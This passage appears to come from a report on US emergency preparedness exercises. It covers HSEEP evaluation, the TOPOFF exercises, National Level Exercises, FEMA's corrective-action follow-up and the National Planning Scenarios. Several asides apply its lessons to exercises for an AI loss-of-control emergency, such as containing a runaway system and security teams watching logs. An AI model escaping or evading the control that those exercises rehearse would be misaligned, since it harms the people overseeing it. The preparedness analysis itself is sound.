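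The 2007 edition dropped the requirement for terrorism scenarios so that planners could use the same method for a hurricane or an industrial accident. DHS also aligned it with the national response plans and target capabilities that the government had adopted since 2003. Around the same time, the government was building a Corrective Action Program system to track improvements after exercises. A White House record of the National Exercise Program's performance lists this system alongside new standard evaluation guides.

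The next revision gave local organizations more freedom. In its *HSEEP Revision Fact Sheet* (2012), DHS promised an emphasis on "flexibility rather than compliance". According to FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013), the revision replaced several volumes with a single document, moved the writing of evaluation guides to an earlier stage of planning, and had each organization choose its own capability targets and critical tasks. Elected and appointed officials would confirm the findings and decide which weaknesses needed further action.

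The 2020 edition continued in this direction. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision* (2020) lists the changes, which include letting organizations use capabilities other than the national core capabilities. The new edition also added methods of analysis, such as reconstructing events and looking for root causes, although both had appeared in the 2003 manual. Corrective actions now had to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound, like objectives.

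Local targets make an exercise more useful to the organization holding it, because a small town with one chemical plant does not need the same warning system as a city with forty. But when each sets its own target, their ratings are not comparable, and a P in one place may reflect a slower response than a U in another.

### Can a host grade itself fairly?

Under HSEEP, an organization can set its own targets, appoint its own evaluators and have its own leaders confirm the results. The manual does not require outside evaluators. In the chlorine exercise, the communications director might well attend the after-action meeting where participants must agree on why her approval took 12 minutes. If she objected, they could attribute the delay to "communication challenges" to avoid offending anyone, but a problem described so vaguely would be very hard to fix.

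There is a reasonable case for letting hosts rate themselves. The 2003 manual told participants not to treat the results as a "report card" and restricted the circulation of reports on exercises it funded. It noted fears that journalists would use the findings to criticize agencies or that terrorists would use them to plan attacks. People are more likely to admit mistakes when they don't expect punishment. Local staff often know why a procedure failed, and they may be more willing to make changes they helped choose. These are good reasons to trust the method as a way of learning, but much weaker reasons to accept a host's ratings as evidence that it is ready.

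The ratings also depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment. A time limit is easy to check, but the choice between P and S depends on whether the evaluator noticed a way to do better. A skilled evaluator nearly always will, so an organization with better evaluators may get worse ratings. Training and written definitions can reduce this problem, but HSEEP doesn't ask two evaluators to rate the same performance independently, which would show how often they disagree.

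Hosts can also choose objectives that they expect to meet. The manual calls for achievable objectives, and a host has obvious reasons to take that to mean easy ones. The same 23-minute warning would have passed with a 30-minute limit. The city could also have made sure that the communications director was at her desk, or chosen an objective that is hard to fail, such as to "discuss" the warning procedure.

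FEMA's guidance provides some protection against hosts avoiding their known weaknesses. FEMA's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) tells planners to look for targets and tasks in earlier after-action reports, so a task that went badly once should come up again. Targets can also come from a risk assessment completed before exercise planning starts, which makes them harder to adjust to suit the players. But nobody outside has to check that the host followed this advice.

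When the clock starts can matter as much as the time limit. The city sent its warnings 23 minutes after the first report but only two minutes after approval. If its objective had been to send warnings within five minutes of approval, it would have passed, and the evaluators might never have looked into the missing deputy.

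## What did the four TOPOFF exercises find?

In July 1998, when the US Senate gave the order that led to TOPOFF, it complained that few top officials had ever participated fully in the government's counterterrorism exercises. Officials had had many opportunities to do so. *Combating Terrorism*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted 201 such exercises in the three years to June 1998, and responders deployed with their equipment in more than half of them.

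After the first exercise, TOPOFF 2000, Congress asked for a series in which each large exercise ended a two-year cycle of seminars and smaller exercises. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which began work in 2003, was fully in charge of the last two. The headcounts below come from *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned* (2009), a review by the department's Office of Inspector General.

| Exercise | Simulated attacks | Notice to players | People |
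|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000, May 2000 | Plague in Denver; mustard gas in Portsmouth, New Hampshire | Officially none | More than 6,500 |
| TOPOFF 2, May 2003 | Radioactive bomb in Seattle; plague in Chicago | Announced | 8,500 |
| TOPOFF 3, April 2005 | Plague in New Jersey; mustard gas and a bomb in New London, Connecticut | Announced | More than 10,000 |
| TOPOFF 4, October 2007 | Radioactive bombs in Portland, Oregon; Phoenix, Arizona; and Guam | Announced | More than 650 evaluators, plus players |

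### Denver and Portsmouth, 2000

In the Denver scenario, terrorists had released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts center three days before the exercise began. The first sign of the attack was a rush of patients who seemed to have flu. According to *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise*, by Hoffman and Norton (2000), who took part as state health officials, hospitals had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths by the end of the first day. Two days later there were 3,700 cases and 950 deaths. *Chemical or Biological Terrorist Attacks*, a review of hospital preparedness, describes hospitals receiving up to ten times their normal number of patients.

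Antibiotics reached Denver quickly, but most residents would not have received them in time. The Los Angeles Times' *Medicines Stockpiled as Precaution* reports that a simulated shipment from the national stockpile arrived by plane, and workers then spent hours counting and bagging pills. A distribution site could handle only 140 people an hour. At that rate, a single site open day and night would have needed more than five months to serve the city's 555,000 residents. Meanwhile, officials debated by telephone who should get pills and how many, which one Denver emergency doctor called "conference call hell". The stockpile's director thought the exercise had exaggerated how hard it was to repackage the drugs, but the stockpile later acquired machines that could bag at least 4,500 pills an hour.

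Participants and observers disagreed about whether anyone was clearly in charge. *Plague on Your City* (Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, 2001) found that leadership roles and authority were uncertain. Hoffman and Norton thought the lines of authority were clear and that decisions were slow because too many people joined the calls. Hoffman was the state epidemiologist, and a law passed two months earlier had created a governor's committee to handle this kind of epidemic. He may well have known who was in charge when people in hospitals and federal agencies did not.

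The hospitals soon had too many patients to isolate, and health workers could not trace contacts fast enough. Officials therefore ordered all two million people in metropolitan Denver to stay at home. They then realized that essential workers would need antibiotics and protective equipment, and that everyone else would need food within days. Hoffman and Norton's main lesson was that officials have to put as much effort into stopping the spread of a disease as into treating the sick. In the exercise, officials worked hard to meet the hospitals' demands for help, but those demands could only grow while the plague kept spreading.

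In the Portsmouth scenario, a van exploded at a dock and released mustard gas. Federal coordinators arrived within an hour, according to *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) by the National Response Team, the federal agencies that deal with chemical and oil spills. But the agencies on the scene never set up a proper unified command, in which organizations with overlapping responsibilities run a response together. In the resulting confusion, they made poor use of some of the available technical experts. The president's simulated emergency declaration also came earlier than planners had expected, so responders got less practice managing without it.

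The exercise cost $3.5 million, according to a news item at the time (Cole, *Terrorism*, 2000). Some agencies acted on what they had learned; the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, planned a secure website for health officials (Nextgov, *Preparing for bio attacks*, 2001). Fourteen months after the exercise, a FEMA director told senators that the agency was still working on other lessons (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *FEMA's Role in Managing Bioterrorist Attacks*, 2001).

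### Should players know what is coming?

The organizers called TOPOFF 2000 a "no-notice" exercise, but Hoffman and Norton say that Colorado's health department learned the probable weekend and the possible diseases in advance and began preparing about eight weeks ahead. The department assigned 25 employees to response teams, reserved conference rooms and installed telephones and computers. Before the exercise, Hoffman told the Denver weekly Westword that he expected anthrax or bubonic plague (*A Plague on All Your Houses*). During the exercise, controllers gave decision-makers information that they would not have had in a real epidemic, as Inglesby and colleagues point out. Denver therefore probably performed better than it would have in a real attack, which makes its failures more worrying.

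The organizers of TOPOFF 2 gave up surprise and introduced players to the scenario through a series of seminars. The *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report* (2003) argues that people learn more when exercises gradually become harder, and that they also get to know the officials they would work with in an emergency. Participants at every level of government said the approach was very valuable.

The same report contains a good argument against it. When the simulated bomb exploded in Seattle, many responders already knew that it was radioactive. In a real attack, rescuers might rush in before anyone discovered the radiation. So the exercise could show how well crews handled a radioactive site, but not how long they would take to recognize one.

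An announced exercise is better for training, and an event with 10,000 participants would be almost impossible to keep secret from them. But only a surprise exercise can test whether anyone notices the attack and how well they cope in the first few hours. Planners of an AI loss-of-control exercise would face the same choice, because a security team that knows an exercise is due this week will read its logs more carefully than usual.

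### Seattle and Chicago, 2003

After the Seattle bomb, officials needed to know where the radioactive material had gone so they could decide which areas to close and when to reopen the transportation system. Federal, state and local agencies collected data but coordinated badly, and top officials struggled to get timely and consistent information. They also received plume models, which predict where the material from an explosion will travel. Many officials did not understand the limits of these predictions, which become much less useful once crews have taken measurements on the ground. According to the *TOPOFF 2 After Action Summary Report*, the White House's Homeland Security Council was leading an effort to fix the modeling process.

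In the Chicago area, 64 hospitals took part in the plague scenario. Calls overwhelmed the telephones in at least one place, and three amateur radio operators had to keep that place in contact with the others. Sending a fax to every hospital took up to two hours. Staff often copied figures by hand onto a form and faxed it to a collection point, where someone else added them up by hand and entered them into a computer, and each step could introduce errors.

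Illinois did better than Denver at unpacking and distributing the stockpile, but neighboring jurisdictions gave the public inconsistent information about who should seek antibiotics and when. The exercise also ended too early to show the worst of the epidemic. Far fewer than half of the infected people had reached the medical system by then.

### New Jersey and Connecticut, 2005

TOPOFF 3 began a month before the simulated attacks. From March 4, intelligence analysts received invented reports about a terrorist network called the Universal Adversary. Planners based the network on real groups and gave its members names, photographs and driver's license numbers, so that analysts could follow clues as they would in a real investigation. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) describes intelligence play before the main exercise as new, but the TOPOFF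 2 summary reports some in 2003.

The intelligence planners said that analysts had identified acts they could have prevented, and that nobody had mistaken the invented reports for real ones. The inspectors could not confirm this because they were given a briefing instead of the planning meeting they had asked to attend, and they could not get into the debriefings afterwards. The planners had deliberately played down prevention, so the exercise was a better test of how agencies shared intelligence than of whether they could stop an attack.

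A contractor ran the Virtual News Network, a simulated television channel that broadcast four to eight hours a day during the exercise. Officials practiced giving interviews and press briefings, and controllers used the broadcasts to deliver injects. TOPOFF 2000 had also used the network. Britain and Canada held linked exercises, Atlantic Blue and Triple Play, in which the three countries practiced sharing intelligence and coordinating their public statements.

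The inspector general concluded that TOPOFF 3 had met its objectives but had revealed a fundamental lack of understanding of the new National Response Plan at every level of government. One source of confusion was that the plan involved two federal coordinators with similar titles:

| | Principal Federal Official | Federal Coordinating Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The secretary of homeland security | The president |
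| Main job | Represent the secretary locally and keep the secretary informed | Manage federal aid to the state |
| Authority | No direct authority over the other coordinator or other federal and state officials | Can direct federal agencies to help after a presidential declaration |

In one location, the Principal Federal Official brought in support staff from his own agency, who treated him as the agency's head rather than as the secretary's representative. Officials also processed some state requests for help without telling either coordinator, and often canceled missions without properly notifying state and local authorities.

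Some participants went back to the old Federal Response Plan. The inspector general treated this as part of the confusion, but the participants had a reasonable excuse. DHS had released the new plan only in January, and the old one remained in effect until April 14, six days after the exercise ended. FEMA's national training on the new plan began on April 13. The exercise showed that people were not ready to use the new plan, but not whether it would work once they had learned it.

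Federal officials also sent New Jersey a mobile hospital with 10,000 beds. Participants said nobody had asked for it, and the state did not know how to staff it or who would pay.

### Making room for the military

The planners wanted the Department of Defense to take part in TOPOFF 3, but by law it could help only after a state had exhausted its own resources. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, state planners said the simulated attacks in New Jersey and Connecticut would not have exhausted those states' resources, and that the scenario "created an artificiality" to bring the military in. In a real emergency, the governors would first have sent specialized National Guard teams, and the military task forces that went to both states would probably not have deployed. Federal grants had made it harder to include the military realistically, because better-equipped states were less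 likely to need its help.

Other federal help also arrived too soon. Participants said that in a real emergency the joint federal field offices would not have opened for six or seven days, longer than the whole exercise lasted. The military and civilian agencies did learn about each other's work, but because the help came so early, states got little practice at managing alone. Some participants also said the implausible scenario had made it harder to meet their own objectives.

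### What did it cost, and who knew how to run it?

The DHS office in charge of TOPOFF 3 spent about $21.5 million on it, including $13.1 million for the full-scale exercise and $2.5 million for the Virtual News Network. Most of the rest went to planning conferences, seminars and smaller exercises. The full cost to the government is unknown because the office did not ask other federal agencies what they had spent. FEMA estimated its own share at about $500,000. Agencies had to pay from their normal budgets, and some planners thought this led agencies to commit less to the exercise.

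Host states had to agree to pay their costs from federal preparedness grants, and eight states and one territory still applied for the two places. Connecticut spent about $1 million of grant money that it would otherwise have used for smaller exercises of its own, which might have suited local needs better. Its employees also put in about 15,000 hours, worth another $1 million. New Jersey spent about $1.4 million in grants, plus about $450,000 in salaries for the week of the exercise alone. The DHS Office of Inspector General thought requiring states to use their grants was a sensible way to ensure their commitment, but suggested reimbursing some of the staff time.

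The government also depended on one contractor, which had worked on the series since TOPOFF 2. The inspector general found that the responsible office could not continue the series without a contractor's expertise, and that it would lose valuable knowledge if it lost this one. The office shared this concern, but said that its federal staff also had much of this knowledge and that hiring temporary employees would cost too much.

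Contractors also helped to design, run and evaluate the exercises, which raises the same doubts as a host that grades itself.

### Portland, Phoenix and Guam, 2007

FCW's *Secretive TopOff 4 exercise tests multiagency preparedness for WMD attacks* (2006) describes a June 2006 command post exercise held to prepare for TOPOFF 4, with more than 4,000 people from over 85 organizations. Leaders and their staffs practiced without moving responders into the field. More than 100 organizations, including partners from Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, then helped plan the main exercise.

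The Department of Homeland Security's *Top Officials 4 (TOPOFF 4) After Action Quick Look Report* (2007), a preliminary account published a month after the exercise, describes a quick, well-coordinated response to the explosions. Federal agencies passed information to state and local officials through Arizona's new intelligence-sharing center. A federal modeling center delivered its radiation forecasts under revised procedures, but decision-makers still had trouble interpreting the forecasts and explaining them to the public, as they had in Seattle four years earlier. Some places also had several unified commands at once, although a unified command is meant to coordinate all the responding agencies through a single structure.

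TOPOFF 4 had 650 evaluators, but the evidence from it is weaker because some of them were poorly prepared. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that some agencies chose their evaluators so late that they had only a short training session the day before the exercise. Evaluators at two federal and public information centers, including one in Portland, admitted that they did not clearly understand what they were supposed to evaluate.

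The Senate's original complaint had also returned in a different form. Cabinet secretaries and governors had taken part in TOPOFF 3, although not continuously. But when TOPOFF 4 ended, some federal agencies still had not named a representative to the committee overseeing the exercises or set aside money to take part. Departments apparently found it harder to commit staff to two years of planning than to send a secretary for a few hours. Committee members said the program had come to seem too focused on DHS's own objectives and of little value to other agencies.

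### Problems that kept coming back

The TOPOFF 2 summary described the exercise as a baseline against which officials could rigorously compare later ones. But the later exercises took place in different cities, with different attacks and a new national plan, so a better result might only mean an easier scenario or a better-prepared host. Jackson and McKay recommend looking for recurring failures, which are more informative because local mistakes are unlikely to explain a problem that appears in several cities.

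Several problems reappeared. In TOPOFF 2, the simulated plague in Illinois did not qualify as a major disaster under the main federal disaster relief law, which did not mention biological attacks, so Illinois got a more limited emergency declaration. Congress had not changed the law by TOPOFF 3, and participants were still confused about which declaration provided which kind of help. Both exercises also showed that the government needed a second team of experts to advise on attacks in two places at once, but it still had only one.

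The clearest example is the Homeland Security Advisory System, which used five colors, from green to red, to show the risk of a terrorist attack. No one had raised the level to red before TOPOFF 2, even in an exercise. Seattle and King County raised their own local levels early, which left officials elsewhere unsure what level applied to them. The secretary of homeland security then raised selected areas to red, and later the whole country. Officials added to the confusion by calling even a regional change a rise in the "national threat level". Many agencies did not know what to do at red, or what other agencies would do.

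According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the official report on TOPOFF 3 found that participants still did not understand the alert system or use it consistently. After TOPOFF 4, evaluators again reported that the purpose, definitions and consequences of the alert levels were unclear. The same problem had appeared in three exercises over four years.

Program managers knew about the problem but told the inspectors that fixing it required policy decisions beyond their office's authority. The report on TOPOFF 3 did not assign corrective actions, and FEMA's Corrective Action Program started only in 2007. After TOPOFF 4, the Homeland Security Council made the alert system a priority, but by the time of the inspector general's 2009 review, nobody had decided whether to track the work through the Corrective Action Program or leave it to the council.

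## How does the US National Exercise Program work, and does it fix what it finds?

TOPOFF eventually became part of the National Exercise Program, which has a stronger legal basis. Federal law requires FEMA to hold national exercises, but in 2010 inspectors found no law or presidential order that clearly required other agencies to fix the problems found in those exercises.

### The legal basis

In 1988 President Reagan ordered FEMA to coordinate a program of national security emergency exercises. The Congressional Research Service notes that his order did not require the exercises to be national in scope or to involve many agencies. The current program grew out of Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8, which President George W. Bush issued in December 2003. The directive required the secretary of homeland security to write a multiyear exercise plan and submit it to the Homeland Security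 Council, a White House body of cabinet secretaries and senior officials. It did not set how often national exercises should take place.

Three TOPOFF exercises had taken place when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, but federal agencies and their partners were still largely unprepared. Congress responded with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which created the two-year requirement. The exercises must test whether governments can detect and prevent catastrophic terrorism, and whether they can work together to respond to and recover from catastrophes of any kind. The law also shifted attention from senior federal officials to everyone who would take part in a response, including states, localities and tribes.

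In March 2011 President Obama replaced the 2003 directive with Presidential Policy Directive 8, which made exercises part of a wider national preparedness system, alongside planning, organization, equipment and training. The two-year requirement survived because it was in a statute, which only Congress can repeal.

### Committees and tiers

The Principals Committee often guides the choice of subject, but several other committees also influenced the program in its early years. The DHS Office of Inspector General's 2009 review of the TOPOFF exercises describes an Executive Steering Committee, with members from departments such as Defense, Energy and Justice, that set the schedule and coordinated the agencies. The steering committee reported to a White House policy committee, which recommended priorities, objectives and corrective actions to a group of deputy cabinet secretaries.

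The program originally sorted exercises into four tiers, according to how important it was for federal agencies to take part.

| Tier | Exercises |
|---|---|
| I | Exercises directed by the White House on government-wide strategy and policy |
| II | Other exercises on federal strategy and policy, with significant use of simulation |
| III | Federal exercises with an operational, tactical or organizational focus |
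| IV | State, territorial, local, tribal and private-sector exercises |

There were five Tier I exercises a year. The National Level Exercise was the only one of them based on action rather than discussion.

Holding a National Level Exercise every year proved too demanding. While planners were preparing the 2009 exercise, they were also working on those for 2010 and 2011, and some doubted that they could evaluate one exercise and use its lessons in the next. FEMA decided to switch to a two-year planning cycle starting in 2013. Its current four-year cycle allows for two National Level Exercises, along with smaller exercises that FEMA helps local organizations run.

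From 2022 to 2025, the National Exercise Program helped run tabletop exercises for the Jewish Federation of Detroit with synagogue security teams, police, firefighters and private companies. On March 12, 2026, a driver rammed a vehicle into Temple Israel, a synagogue near Detroit, and the vehicle caught fire inside. Staff locked the building down, and about 50 employees and 104 children got out unhurt, according to meeting notes from the state emergency managers' association, NEMA (2026). A Michigan State Police official told the association that earlier preparations had helped the response. Those preparations also included federal security grants and a full-scale exercise in 2018, so it is hard to tell how much the tabletops contributed.

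### The exercises since TOPOFF

The national exercises have changed names several times. FEMA called them Capstone Exercises in 2014 and 2016, and went back to National Level Exercises (NLEs) in 2018.

| Exercise | Main scenario |
|---|---|
| NLE 2009 | Preventing terrorists from entering and attacking the United States |
| NLE 2010 | An improvised nuclear device in Indianapolis |
| NLE 2011 | Earthquakes in the central United States |
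| NLE 2012 | A cyberattack |
| Capstone 2014 | An earthquake and tsunami |
| Capstone 2016 | International threats that required a response at home, in five separate exercises |
| NLE 2018 | A hurricane on the Mid-Atlantic coast |
| NLE 2020 | Cybersecurity (mostly cancelled) |
| NLE 2022 | An earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, with a tsunami and a large oil spill |
| NLE 2024 | A hurricane in Hawaii, with cyberattacks in Guam disrupting supplies |
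| NLE 2026 | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |

The exercises have not alternated between adversaries and natural disasters since 2016, although the Congressional Research Service describes them that way. FEMA cancelled most of the cybersecurity exercise in 2020, and the next two exercises were about an earthquake and a hurricane. The 2024 exercise included cyberattacks, but only as a complication. The next full exercise mainly about an adversary therefore came ten years after the 2016 one.

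### The 2011 earthquake exercise

DHS inspectors watched the 2011 exercise, and the DHS Office of Inspector General's *National Level Exercise 2011* (2011) gives an idea of how much work these events involve. The scenario began on May 16 with a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on the New Madrid fault and a smaller one nearby, which together damaged eight states. More than 4,000 federal employees from 43 departments and agencies took part over four days, and controllers sent the players about 13,000 injects (scenario updates).

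Preparations had begun the previous September with a seminar on national plans. At a workshop that winter, the eight states worked out which resources they had and which they would need from elsewhere. Planners expected about 30 people at a tabletop exercise in April, but close to 350 came.

The states supplied six of the exercise's eight objectives, the Department of Health and Human Services supplied one, and FEMA's administrator, Craig Fugate, chose the last. Fugate wanted the exercise to "break the system". Earlier exercises had ended when the response was about to fail, but this time the players continued, to see which parts failed. They found that FEMA's process for tracking and assigning resources might not handle all the requests that Fugate's strategy would generate. This finding was useful because it gave FEMA specific software and training to examine.

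Real tornadoes and floods had hit most of the participating states in the preceding weeks, and they disrupted the exercise. Four states and one FEMA region dropped out, so controllers had to simulate them. FEMA's experienced staff were busy with the real emergencies, so less experienced colleagues took their places and sometimes had to ask them for help. Some employees tried to do both jobs at once. FEMA also reduced the night shift, which led to poor handovers.

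Two federal agencies did not take part in the main exercise or simulate their activities, although the program's rules required one or the other. FEMA officials weren't sure whether the real disasters were the reason. No rule set how much an agency had to contribute, so each decided for itself.

The disruptions make the results harder to interpret. Poor handovers and inexperienced players might mean that FEMA would struggle with an earthquake, or only that its best people were elsewhere that week. An AI exercise could easily have the same problem, since the engineers who would contain a runaway system are probably the ones a company would least want to spare.

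### The 2026 exercise

NLE 2026 is about consequence management, which means dealing with the effects of an attack rather than catching the attackers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the exercise's objectives include promoting good cybersecurity practices, coordinating federal agencies and managing resources during cyber incidents, and testing how well participants share information and communicate with the public. Participants include Colorado, the FEMA region that covers it, and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric utilities.

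In November 2026, while the exercise was still under way, a series of real outages affected several industries within days. Microsoft's email stopped working, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all planes for more than four hours, and banks, United Airlines and Apple had disruptions. Government officials said the causes were maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. Two FEMA officials told the Washington Post that they had trouble believing it was a coincidence, and one of them said, "This is scary, and there is no leadership" (Ma, 2026, *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages*).

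Two anonymous FEMA officials either lacked good information or did not trust what they had heard, even though their agency was running an exercise on sharing information during a cyber emergency. They may not be typical of FEMA, and they may have been wrong about the cause.

Besides FEMA's exercise, CISA scheduled a national cyber exercise, Cyber Storm X, for fall 2026, and the Departments of Energy and Health and Human Services run large exercises of their own. The Congressional Research Service points out that these departments do not have to coordinate their exercises with FEMA's, and that the government might not combine the lessons. An AI emergency could involve all of these agencies, so a weakness that one found might matter a great deal to the others.

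### What happened to TOPOFF 4's corrections?

Before FEMA set up the Corrective Action Program in 2007, individual agencies planned their own corrections, but problems involving several agencies remained unresolved because no agency could direct the others. The program gave them a shared database for recording each correction, assigning it to an agency and tracking it until completion. It also had a timetable, and TOPOFF 4, in October 2007, was the first exercise in the series to use it.

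| Step | Time allowed after the exercise | What happened after TOPOFF 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold an after-action conference and finish the report | 30 days | Conference in January 2008; report sent to a White House committee in March 2008 |
| Rank the corrective actions | 60 days | June 2008 |
| Assign them to agencies | 90 days | After September 2008 |
| Report on progress | Monthly from each agency | No updates in the database as of March 2009 |

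The after-action report was in review for a year. The White House committee sent it to FEMA for a security check in June 2008, and FEMA sent it to DHS headquarters in November. In March 2009, about 17 months after the exercise, DHS still had not approved releasing it to the agencies that took part.

Even an approved report would not have reached many people. DHS marked all the TOPOFF reports "For Official Use Only" because they might contain sensitive information, and it lent copies to a limited number of agencies. In April 2008 FEMA held a one-day conference on the lessons of TOPOFF 4 and invited officials from 56 states and territories. Only 26 sent representatives, and the presentation on the lessons lasted half an hour.

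There were 54 corrective actions in all. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA’s Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) found that planners had built ten of them into the 2009 exercise:

| Subject | Corrective actions | In the 2009 exercise? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 19 | No |
| Radiological attacks | 12 | No |
| Response | 12 | No |
| Terrorism prevention and protection | 10 | Yes |
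| Outside the scope of TOPOFF 4 | 1 | No |

The ten that carried over mostly concerned communication and coordination. One was to find an email system with distribution lists that staff could change easily, and another was to write down how companies and charities would take part in future national exercises. (Companies had been confused about their role in TOPOFF 4, and FEMA had not budgeted for recruiting them.)

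Half of the ten corrections called only for someone to "consider", "evaluate" or "investigate" something. An agency could consider using chat rooms, decide against them and truthfully report the correction complete. Players did use chat rooms and web conferences throughout the 2009 exercise. But the inspectors described only how the exercise gave agencies a chance to check the ten corrections, not whether the corrections had worked.

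None of the ten dealt with the color-coded alert system, although an exercise about preventing terrorism would have been a good place to test it again.

### Why FEMA changes the threat

FEMA left out the other 44 because it preferred to change the type of threat each time, so that it would eventually test everything. Officials said that TOPOFF 4 and earlier exercises had concentrated on emergency response and law enforcement, and had paid too little attention to intelligence and prevention. If every exercise tested the same capabilities, the country would never discover its other weaknesses.

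FEMA also pointed out that other agencies were covering some of the subjects it had left out. The Department of Energy's Empire 09 exercise dealt with a radioactive bomb in a city, and the Environmental Protection Agency's Liberty RadEx 2010 dealt with long-term recovery from such an attack.

This is a good argument for variety, especially for skills that only one kind of disaster requires. Testing radiation monitoring again in an exercise about border security would have made little sense. The argument is weaker for problems that turn up in every kind of emergency, such as confusion about who is in charge, because planners can test those again in any scenario. The ten corrections that FEMA carried over mostly addressed such problems, but some of the 12 response corrections it left out probably did too.

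Alternating between threats also delays follow-up. If the next exercise on a similar threat is four years away, many of the people who made the original mistakes will have changed jobs before anyone checks the correction. After the cancellation in 2020, the wait for another cyber exercise was six years.

### FEMA's lack of authority

FEMA entered the corrective actions into the database, but each agency decided whether to carry out its own and whether to report on them. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that some agencies had never named anyone to oversee the work. Agencies often did not replace people who left this role. FEMA managers admitted that running the exercises had received more emphasis than correcting the problems they revealed.

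The inspectors recommended regulations requiring agencies to name a responsible person and keep the database up to date. FEMA agreed that the work needed oversight but opposed regulation, and suggested working with the White House on something like a presidential directive. A directive might well have been more effective, since a White House order carries more weight with a cabinet department than a FEMA rule. The inspectors accepted the idea but kept their recommendation open until they could see what FEMA and the White House produced.

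For the 2011 exercise, the White House's National Security Staff asked FEMA to identify problems immediately. FEMA had each participating state, region and agency name three, then combined these into a list and assigned each problem to an agency. FEMA officials called this a major step forward and said it was the first time anyone had identified and addressed such problems so quickly. FEMA did identify the problems quickly, but in September, four months after the exercise, the agencies still had not sent the National Security Staff any recommendations for solving them.

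The DHS Office of Inspector General proposed another way around FEMA's lack of authority. Most large federal agencies have their own inspector general, who could check whether the agency had taken part properly and made its assigned corrections. Inspectors general couldn't order an agency to act either, but they could report its failure to Congress. FEMA would find that awkward, because it needs the agency as a partner in the next exercise.

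Agencies also have less reason to take exercises seriously when nothing changes afterwards. The program's 2007 implementation plan described "exercise fatigue", in which repeated exercises use up an agency's limited time and staff, and warned that this fatigue gets worse when the exercises do not lead to noticeable improvements.

### The record since 2020

In May 2020, 13 years after the Corrective Action Program began, the GAO found that FEMA still "lacks a formal mechanism" for recording and tracking lessons and corrective actions. DHS agreed to improve its tracking. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has since introduced a Continuous Improvement Program and an Issue Resolution System, which prioritize disaster after-action reports and set deadlines for completing them.

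These systems address one of the failures after TOPOFF 4, the long delay before the report appeared. But the deadline is for finishing a report, not for fixing the problems in it, and the description refers to reports on real disasters rather than exercises. In its July 2026 brief, the Congressional Research Service still warned that the benefits of National Level Exercises could be lost without greater accountability. It suggested that Congress could examine the findings of NLE 2026, track the corrections, provide dedicated funding for them, and require agencies to report after each exercise.

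The best public evidence on whether the program fixes what it finds is discouraging, but it is more than a decade old. FEMA may have become much better at follow-up since then. The government does not publish the results of recent exercises, so outsiders cannot compare the problems found in 2018 with those found in 2022, or learn how many corrections were completed. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the government could publish the number of overdue corrections without revealing what they are.

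### Cuts at FEMA

FEMA has also lost many experienced people. It averaged about 25,134 employees in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026), which warns that staff reductions and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness. ASIS's *FEMA Workforce Reductions Affected Emergency Response Capacity, GAO Finds* reports that 55 percent more employees left than the year before, and that the agency lost institutional knowledge with them.

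Some of the cuts affected preparedness directly. In September 2025 FEMA closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division, which helped the public prepare for disasters. The agency confirmed the closure in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026). In February 2026 FEMA suspended all activities of its National Training and Education Division that did not directly support the soccer World Cup, according to a notice from FEMA (2026). Training for the host cities continued, and that spring officials in four host areas, including Boston and Philadelphia, practiced for emergencies in simulations run by FEMA's training university, according to a May bulletin from FEMA (2026).

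The 2006 law that requires national exercises also bars DHS from cuts that would significantly hamper FEMA's ability to respond to disasters (Hersher, 2026, for NPR). Unions sued under this law to stop the job cuts, according to FEDagent's *FEMA's Future*. FEMA later reversed some of them. *FEMA walks back Noem's purge ahead of hurricanes and the World Cup* (Chaedrol, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the agency was recalling roughly 200 temporary disaster workers it had released in January.

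None of these figures counts exercise staff separately, so the effect on the National Exercise Program is uncertain. FEMA still started NLE 2026 on schedule in April. The cuts may do more damage to the follow-up, which already suffered in 2010 when the people responsible for corrections left and nobody replaced them.

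## Should a program rehearse a fixed set of scenarios?

FEMA changes the threat from one National Level Exercise to the next. In the 2000s the US government also tried using a standard set of fifteen disasters for every agency and city to plan around. Anyone starting a program of AI exercises would face the same choice between varying the threat and using a fixed set of scenarios.

### The National Planning Scenarios

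A working group of officials from across the federal government wrote the fifteen scenarios. Janet Benini of the White House's Homeland Security Council chaired it, and state and local officials reviewed the drafts. According to *National Planning Scenarios* (2006), the group wanted the fewest credible disasters that would cover the full range of tasks responders might have to perform.

| Type | Scenarios | Number |
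|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Anthrax, plague, contaminated food, livestock disease | 4 |
| Chemical attack | Blister agent, toxic industrial chemicals, nerve agent, chlorine | 4 |
| Other attack | Nuclear bomb, radioactive "dirty" bombs, conventional bombs, cyberattack | 4 |
| Natural disaster | Pandemic influenza, earthquake, hurricane | 3 |

Twelve of the fifteen scenarios were attacks. According to *The National Preparedness System* (Bea 2005), a report for Congress, DHS explained that attacks with weapons of mass destruction were the gravest threat and generally called for capabilities the country lacked. The working group added a disclaimer that the government had no credible, specific intelligence that anyone was planning these attacks.

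Each file followed the same outline, with a narrative of the disaster, assumptions about the location, timeline, weather and other conditions, and estimates of the deaths, damage, disruption, cost and long-term illness. Separate volumes described the attackers, the same Universal Adversary that analysts tracked in TOPOFF 3. The files generally didn't name a city, so planners could adapt the figures to their own.

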